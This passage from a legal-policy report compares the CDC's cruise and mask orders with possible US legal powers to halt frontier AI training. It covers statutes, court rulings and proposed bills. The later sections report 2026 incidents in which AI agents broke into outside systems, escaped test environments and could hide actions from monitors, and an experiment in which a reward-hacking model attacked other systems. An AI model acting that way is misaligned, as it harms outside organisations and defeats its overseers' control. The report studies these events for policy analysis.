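The government tried to move the mask-order case to Orlando, where another judge was hearing a similar challenge by a traveller named Lucas Wall. It warned that the two judges might issue conflicting nationwide injunctions. Mizelle refused in November 2021, calling the fear "ill-founded" because the plaintiffs had not asked for such an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Biden*. On 18 April 2022, however, she vacated the mask order nationwide, which cancelled it rather than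 forbidding officials to enforce it.

Mizelle read the list in Section 361 as the limit of the CDC's power. She rejected the government's best argument, that masks counted as "sanitation", and held that they did not qualify as one of the "other measures" either (Network for Public Health Law, 2023). She also found that the CDC should have sought public comment and had not adequately explained its reasoning. Merryday had found much the same faults in the cruise order.

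Her reading was stricter than the Supreme Court's. A mask is meant to stop the virus passing from one person to another, so it is much closer than an eviction ban to isolating the disease. The judge in Orlando, in the same district, reached the opposite result on the same mask order and granted summary judgment to the CDC (Eleventh Circuit, 2023). Both judges ruled after the Supreme Court had issued its opinion.

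The Transportation Security Administration stopped enforcing the mask mandate on the day of Mizelle's ruling, and airlines soon made masks optional. The end of the mandate also removed one of the benefits the CDC was offering cruise lines in its voluntary programme, which ended three months later.

The government appealed, but the public health emergency ended in May 2023, and the mask order would have expired with it. On 22 June the Eleventh Circuit held the case moot. It vacated Mizelle's judgment and told her to dismiss the suit because it saw no reason to expect the CDC to bring the order back, according to Law360's *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. et al v. Biden et al*. Wilson (2023), one of the three judges who had reversed themselves in the cruise case, wrote the opinion. Five days later 21 states dropped their challenge to the mask order.

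The CDC thus did better by continuing its appeal in the mask case than by abandoning the cruise case. Mizelle's judgment no longer has legal force, although lawyers can still cite her reasoning. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide in either case what Section 361 allows the agency to require of travelers or the companies that carry them.

### The end of deference to agencies

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), when a statute was unclear, courts accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and held that judges must use their independent judgment to find the best reading.

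The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end Chevron deference makes it harder for the CDC to defend a broad reading of "other measures". Before then, the agency's lawyers could argue that the phrase was ambiguous and that courts should defer to its reasonable interpretation. The change may make little practical difference, because the courts that ruled against the CDC in 2021 and 2022 had not deferred to it.

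The CDC still has an argument based on the statute's wording. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may give an agency discretion, and judges then decide where that discretion ends and whether the agency has used it reasonably. Section 361 seems to grant such discretion, because it lets officials make the regulations that are necessary "in [their] judgment". A court could therefore let the CDC choose between, for example, seven and 14 days of isolation. But the court would still decide for itself whether the agency could keep a healthy ship from taking passengers, and it would start from the Supreme Court's 2021 reading of the statute.

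Congress could settle the question by rewriting the section, but it had not done so by 2023, when Misrahi urged it to spell out the CDC's powers over ships.

### Quarantine after a cruise in 2026

The CDC used its quarantine power on cruise passengers again in May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes hantavirus on the M/V Hondius that killed three people. People catch most hantaviruses from rodent droppings, but this one may in rare cases spread from person to person. Eighteen passengers from the United States went to the National Quarantine Unit in Nebraska, and the CDC's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, signed quarantine orders for two of them, according to the Associated Press' *US health officials order quarantine for 2 passengers from cruise ship* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC orders M/V Hondius passengers to stay in quarantine* reported that the agency issued the orders under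 the Public Health Service Act.

These orders applied to two people who had already left the ship. Section 361 expressly provides for detaining individuals, so the government did not need to rely on the phrase "other measures," whose meaning had been disputed in the cruise and mask cases. The orders also did not stop a ship from sailing or set conditions for a cruise line.

Angela Perryman, one of the two passengers, wanted to finish her quarantine at home in Florida. Federal officials would let passengers leave only if their states agreed to strict monitoring, which for Perryman meant daily visits and round-the-clock surveillance (Swenson and Stobbe, 2026, *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine*). Florida refused and offered a daily check by video or telephone instead. Perryman asked for a medical review, and the CDC's reviewer, Michael Bell, concluded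 that Florida's plan was adequate and that she should go home if the state took responsibility for her.

Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. overruled Bell on 15 June. His order kept Perryman in Nebraska and did not address the details of Bell's nine-page report, according to *RFK Jr. orders passenger from hantavirus-stricken cruise to remain in quarantine* (McPhillips, 2026). Perryman had no symptoms, and six days of the quarantine remained. Gostin, who had defended the CDC's authority over cruise ships in 2021, called the decision "an egregious violation" of her rights. Bell had objected that a less restrictive measure would have protected the public just as well, but he had not questioned the government's power to quarantine an exposed traveller.

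## Could a US agency stop AI training under present law?

As of December 2026, no federal statute expressly lets an agency order a halt to frontier AI training. The government would have to rely on a law written for another purpose, as the CDC did with Section 361. The main candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a sanctions law of 1977; the Export Control Reform Act of 2018; and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct industry towards defence needs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two AI models out of service for more than two weeks, but it did not stop any model training.

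President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI did not claim such a power either. It set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Sanctions law after the tariff ruling

IEEPA lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. He must first declare a national emergency. He can then "prevent or prohibit" transactions, among other measures, but only if they involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

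A halt to training would have to meet both conditions. The government could call the threat foreign if it feared that another country would steal the finished model, but a model that escaped its developer's control would be a threat from an American data centre. The property condition is easier to meet on paper, because large developers often have foreign investors and courts have read "interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But an American company training a model on its own chips is a poor example of a foreign transaction.

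The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the President's power to "regulate … importation". Six justices held that this phrase does not cover tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent suggested, the other eight verbs in the Act's list would be "wasted ink". Judge Merryday had made much the same argument about inspection and fumigation in the cruise case.

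IEEPA's text supports a halt to AI training better than it supports a tariff, because "prohibit" is one of its nine verbs. But the six justices described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which does not fit a domestic training run. Roberts also noted that IEEPA lacks the sweeping language of a trade law that lets the President take whatever action "he deems necessary". Section 361 contains similar language, so in this respect the CDC's statute was broader than IEEPA.

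The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explained that all six justices in the majority agreed on the statute's text. Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine, and only they joined the passage declining to exempt emergency statutes from it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The three dissenters, led by Brett Kavanaugh, would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs power of this kind. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

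An AI developer could therefore not count on a majority of justices to apply the major questions doctrine, but it might not need them to. Its simplest argument would be that IEEPA does not cover domestic training, which a justice could accept without taking a position on the doctrine. The government would have a stronger case for an order limited to a particular foreign investor or customer, but such an order would not stop the industry.

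### Export controls and the order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

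The government feared that a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities and that other companies' models could find them too. Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

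Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It had sent such letters about sales of advanced chips to China, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two weaknesses in the letter:

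- It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere.
- It treated access to a model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Commerce itself had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

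Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this with software that customers receive only as compiled code. An expert can reconstruct the original source code from compiled code, yet the export rules do not treat giving compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

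The case for controlling weights is stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. Commerce could plausibly require a licence before a company sends weights abroad or lets foreign researchers work with them. A company that depends on those researchers might have to slow or stop training. But its American staff and permanent residents could continue, because training a model in the United States exports nothing.

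Export law does give the government one large advantage, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. The CDC lost on both its lack of public comment and its reasoning. A developer could not easily raise either complaint against Commerce, and would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

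### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

If the Defense Department used these powers to place a priority order for computing time with a cloud company, the company might have to postpone a customer's training run. But the government would need a real defence use for the computers. It could try to allocate them to no one, on the theory that leaving them idle protects the country, but that would use the Act to prevent production when its purpose is to obtain it. Before controlling the general civilian market, the President must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet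 its needs otherwise without serious disruption.

In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report their largest training runs, but it did not require them to get permission for those runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Merryday's reasoning would also count against a halt under this Act. The word "allocate" appears alongside the power to prioritise contracts, and both direct resources towards a defence need. A judge would also ask what limits the power had, since a President who could idle data centres could presumably idle car factories. Without a statute, the President would have to rely on his own constitutional authority. The Supreme Court rejected President Truman's claim to such authority in 1952, after he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

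### What Europe and the states can do

The European Commission has had clearer powers since 2 August 2026, when it gained authority to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

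Even these powers mostly concern models on the market. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model's release. But providers of the most capable models must reduce risks that arise during development, so the Commission might ask a company that already sells such models to change how it trains the next one. The Commission has no express power to order a company to stop a training run.

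California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let officials halt training. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety plans, incident reports and fines.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 its government recommended new powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposal does not define an emergency, so officials would have to decide under pressure what counts as one.

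### Proposals for an express power

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the earliest bill in the table below, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Two House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. None of these proposals had become law by late November.

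| Proposal | Trigger | What it could stop | Who decides, and when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developer does not join a federal testing programme or supply information | Release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Automatic; ends when the developer complies |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A company's AI development | Commerce secretary |
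| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside structured testing | Large commercial systems | Homeland Security, after consulting other officials |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a powerful model | Release | National Security Agency review of 30 days, plus 30 more if needed |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Release or use | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
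| Sanders–Casar bill | System meets the definition of superintelligence | Development and release | Permanent ban |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a company to take part in the Department of Energy's tests before releasing a model, but it sets no score that the model must reach. The duty to take part starts when a company prepares a training run, so a developer that ignored the programme could be fined at least $1 million a day while training. The bill would not let the department order the run to stop. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

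The proposed Kill Switch Act would not cover all frontier AI training. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. But it covers only systems that are offered to outside customers, cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and earned at least $500 million the year before. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

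The FRONTIER Act would grant the power closest to the one the CDC claimed over cruises, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development itself. Its sponsors are still arguing over how far it should override state laws.

A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Their definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Someone would have to decide during training whether an unfinished model was about to reach that level. A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply but measures danger less directly.

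The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, has the clearest test for lifting a restriction. A developer could generally release its model after adopting the National Security Agency's recommendations, and could release it anyway if the government missed its own deadline. The Conditional Sailing Order had no such default approval. Such a rule risks letting a dangerous model through because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

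Court review matters most for the broadest powers. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before any suspension, and it would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Those rules would probably have blocked the June order against Anthropic. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no special court procedure, so a company would have to sue after the government acted.

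Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259–173 and 56–44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected Democrats to press for safety rules on frontier models but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

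### A 60-day halt order

Suppose one company's model causes a serious incident, and the President declares an emergency. On 1 February 2027, the Commerce Department orders every company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to stop until 2 April. It cites IEEPA and export control law.

The developers would have the clearest standing, because the order would apply to them directly. They might still prefer to negotiate, as the cruise lines did. A cloud company that lost rental income could sue, and so could a state that lost tax revenue, if a court accepted Florida's argument. Customers would find it harder, because they would have to show that an unfinished model would have benefited them.

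A developer would probably make four main arguments:

1. Training in the United States is neither a foreign transaction under IEEPA nor an export.
2. Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to let an agency stop a major industry's research.
3. The government had evidence about one company but stopped them all. This is similar to Florida's complaint about ships with no infection aboard.
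4. The government gave the company no notice and no chance to respond, which violated its constitutional right to due process.

The government's best reply to the third argument would be that other companies use similar methods, so one incident reveals a shared danger. It would have more trouble answering the first argument. Under current law, a developer should win, at least against an order this broad.

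The developer might not win in time, though. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order against Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review. At the same pace, the developer would sue on 12 February. If it waited ten weeks for an injunction, as Florida did, the ruling would come on 23 April, three weeks after the halt ended. So it would have to ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The developer's losses would probably count as irreparable, as in Florida's case. But a judge might hesitate to overrule national security officials at such short notice, especially if their evidence was secret.

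Even if AI companies won early in court, they might not be able to resume training. The lower courts that ruled against Trump's tariffs put their decisions on hold during the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, The Regulatory Review reported. A 60-day halt could end before a final ruling, and a court might then dismiss the case as moot. Extending the order would be much riskier for the government, because the companies would have had time to prepare their case.

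Penalties would affect whether a company obeyed an order while challenging it in court. Under the Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion over 60 days. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum penalty would total $60 million over the same period, less than the $100 million in training compute costs required for the Kill Switch Act to cover a system. A company close to finishing a valuable model might decide to pay the penalty and continue training.

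If an express law such as the FRONTIER Act were in force, the companies could no longer argue that Congress had given Commerce no power over development. They would instead dispute whether the risk was imminent and catastrophic, and whether it existed at every company. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, they could raise both points with a judge before the halt began.

### Objections to a halt power

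The June order gave critics reason to fear favouritism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. An official with a general power to stop training could use it to punish a company that criticised the administration.

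Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defended acting first and settling the technical dispute later, since the government cannot recall a dangerous capability once it has spread. That is a good argument for speed, but it does not explain why the government needed to keep its reasons from the company. A judge can hear secret evidence in private within days, and a law could require the government to treat similar models alike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

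There is also a free speech objection. IEEPA does not allow controls on the import or export of "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech's complaint relies on this exception. People use AI models to write and to find information, so cutting off access comes close to restricting speech. A halt to training is easier to defend as regulation of conduct, because the company has not yet published the new model and its existing models remain available. This defense would be weaker if an agency stopped a run because of the opinions it expected the model to express.

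An order against one company would also send its customers to competitors, while an order against all large developers could let smaller ones catch up. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act deliberately accept unequal treatment. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a size threshold can miss a smaller company with a dangerous model.

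Companies may also try to shape the power to suit themselves. Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, and the draft sets high thresholds. These thresholds would protect companies from orders based on minor faults, such as the order Anthropic believes it received in June, but would also make it harder to stop a training run on early evidence, before anyone could estimate how many people the model might harm.

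## How alike are stopping cruises and stopping AI training?

No published work appears to compare the CDC's cruise orders with a halt to AI training. Discussions of the AI slowdowns of 2026 have used other comparisons. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared them to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He added that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's AI task force, used aviation, where he said the country had promoted growth and safety together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The cruise orders differ from both comparisons because the CDC kept a whole industry idle for months and then had to decide when it could restart.

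| | Cruises, 2020–21 | Frontier AI training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 16 brands with port agreements, nine of them under three parent companies | Five large US developers, plus foreign ones |
| Points of control | Ports and the Coast Guard | Data centres and the supply of chips |
| Seeing a breach | Easy: passengers board in public | Hard: training looks like other computing |
| Moving abroad | Ships can leave, but lose their US home ports | Companies can rent computers abroad, and foreign rivals can continue |
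| Harm before the stop | Hundreds of infections and several deaths | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| Who pays | Cruise lines, crews, ports | Developers, chipmakers, people waiting for better models |
| Test for a restart | Virus tests, trial voyages, case thresholds | None that the companies agree on |

### Operators and points of control

The two industries are most alike in having few companies. Six AI companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026: Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so an order to the other five would reach the largest American developers.

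The CDC could define a cruise ship by the number of people it carried. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants new rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he left regulators to set the cutoff, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

A frontier training run needs a huge number of specialised chips working together, in buildings that are hard to hide. The government could order the owners to switch the chips off. But the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions or run safety tests, and an order against training would have to leave those uses alone. OpenAI faced this problem when it paused some of its own work in the summer of 2026 and had to go through its computing jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A government inspector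 would have the same task but know less about the system.

A breach would also be harder to see. Anyone on the pier in Miami can watch 3,000 passengers board a ship, but a data centre training a model looks from the outside much like one serving customers. Even the companies have missed things on their own computers. Before the summer, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which its models used tools. Anthropic discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain-of-thought (its written reasoning), a practice the company avoids because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

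Outsiders could therefore enforce a halt only if they had access to a company's records and staff. Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees.

Cruise ships could leave the country, and Carnival withdrew its ships from US waters in 2020. A data centre can't move, but an AI company might rent computers abroad, and an American order wouldn't cover foreign developers. Clayton rejects a pause for that reason. The risk from AI also crosses borders more easily, because a model trained abroad can reach American computers over the internet, while an infected passenger has to physically return to the US.

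According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills, including one on chip security. Chips are a more useful point of control than data centres here, because the US can restrict chip sales abroad but cannot switch off a foreign data centre.

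### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Two companies halted parts of their own training in 2026 without a government order. OpenAI first did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems after someone mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

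Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from vast amounts of data.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Some research, under tighter controls |
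| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; a few parts longer | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Tests of its defences |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects |

Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company used the time to build a monitor that could step in when a model tried to escape its test environment. OpenAI's September pause followed a new incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, but no incident preceded Anthropic's November delay. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic,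 vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei described the delay as a precaution to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend).

Neither company stopped all its training, and a government order would have to specify which stage it covered. A ban on pretraining alone would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face incident, which was going through reinforcement learning. Banning all reinforcement learning would also stop some of the work that makes models safer. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved its work to more secure systems. It was easier for the CDC to distinguish carrying passengers from keeping an idle ship safe.

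### Would rivals stop together?

In these pauses, as in CLIA's voluntary suspension in March 2020, the companies acted first, after incidents that had damaged their industry's reputation. But CLIA's members all stopped the same activity at once, for a fixed term, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own dates, stages of training and conditions for resuming. Other developers did not have to follow, and in August PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

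Employees of the AI companies asked for more coordination in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed. It also said that a single company can put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, as it said it had done in August. But pacing the whole field, in its view, needs a system that keeps companies from lowering their standards to win a race, and Anthropic wanted one that others could verify.

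On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did not jointly stop training as a result.

Cruise lines had less reason to break a pause than AI developers would. In spring 2020, ports were closing and customers were staying at home, and a customer who sailed with a competitor could come back the next year. AI developers use their current models to help build the next ones, so one developer's lead over the others can grow.

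If a company that is three months ahead of its rival stops for six weeks while the rival continues at its usual pace, its lead falls by half. If both stop, the lead stays at three months. The rival gains even more if its newest model speeds up its research during those six weeks. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

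Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

In 2020 a cruise line could see whether its competitors' ships were in port, but AI companies would have to trust that their rivals had paused. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its training run, or would see the day it began. On 26 October the company's share prospectus also disclosed that the run had been delayed by more than a month. A false statement could have brought legal trouble, so the delay was probably real, but outsiders still can't check the dates.

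Antitrust law may also discourage a joint pause. UA.News reported that competitors who agreed to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A government order would remove that worry and also bind companies that had not agreed.

The White House accord of 29 September did neither. It commits the six companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board review, but does not require anyone to pause. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord has no apparent legal force, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the new task force a role in enforcing it.

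CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. In March 2020, the CDC backed CLIA's promise with an order against any ship that kept sailing. The White House has offered no such protection to AI companies that want to slow down.

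### How much harm had people seen?

When the CDC issued its first order, it knew of more than 700 infections from one ship and feared more outbreaks like it. The AI incidents of 2026 were numerous but less serious. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Supporters of a halt mainly fear something worse that has not happened, such as a model that people can no longer control or one that helps someone build a biological weapon.

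Florida's governor complained in 2021 that the government had shut down the cruise industry "based on very little evidence and very little data" (Fortune, 2021). That was a weak argument against the first order, but an AI company could make it more persuasively against an order to stop training.

The public record also depends on who reports. In an April 2020 statement carried by TravelPulse, CLIA argued that ships seemed unusually dangerous partly because they faced stricter reporting rules than similar places on land. Much of what the public knows about the AI incidents comes from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. An order that stopped only companies with known incidents could punish them for being open, and would give others a reason to look less closely for incidents of their own. Covering the whole sector avoids this, but it also stops companies whose models have caused no incidents.

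### What would count as safe enough?

The CDC could swab a crew and count the infections, but there is no equally simple test for whether an AI model will behave well. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the incidents.

OpenAI's restart on 1 October came closest to a simulated voyage. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, and some reached the live internet. It then patched the flaws they had used and resumed training after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This was a useful test of whether agents trying to escape could get out, but OpenAI designed the test and judged for itself that it had passed. The company also told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws their earlier review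 had found in its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

A restart test could also examine the tasks companies use to train their models. In April, months before its incidents, Anthropic stopped changing these tasks for about a month and checked them. It flagged over 10 percent of them for faults, some of which let a model earn its reward by cheating. As an experiment, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

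The experiment is a good reason to inspect training tasks before a restart. But Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the company does not believe cheating is the only cause of bad behaviour.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability levels. A company would have to show it could manage the risks of one level before moving to the next, much as a cruise ship had to complete each phase of the Conditional Sailing Order. They suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. A regulator could standardise the calculation, but it would measure a model's capability rather than its safety.

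### Who would bear the cost?

A cruise line with no passengers loses most of its income, but an AI company can stop training and still sell the models it has. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, after deciding to delay the next training run. Its shares rose on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7 percent in the morning, and UA.News reported 16 percent over the day. Index funds were buying the shares that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

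Even short pauses cost money and delay research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring its models used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work itself. A longer halt would also hurt chipmakers and the companies that build data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown.

AI researchers would probably suffer less than cruise crews did, because they could do other work. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety and security. The public might lose more than it did in the cruise shutdown, when most passengers lost only a holiday. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long halt would delay treatments for people who are ill now.

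### The airspace closure of 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all take-offs in the United States. It then ordered civil aircraft already in the air to land. About 4,500 landed safely, most within a few hours. Airlines began flying again on 13 September under new security rules, although some airports and many private flights had to wait longer.

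The FAA could act this quickly because its controllers were already tracking the aircraft and talking to the pilots. It also had clear legal authority over US airspace. Few airlines could gain by continuing to fly, since foreign carriers lost access to American airports too. Within two weeks Congress approved $5 billion in direct aid for the airlines and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

The closure is a better guide than the cruise orders to an emergency lasting hours or days, such as a model attacking outside systems. The government would need a list of the largest data centres, someone to call at each one and a way to confirm that the work had stopped. But the closure lasted only two days, which was too short for the problems the CDC faced to develop, such as lawsuits, companies moving abroad and long arguments about when it was safe to restart.

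### The drilling moratorium of 2010

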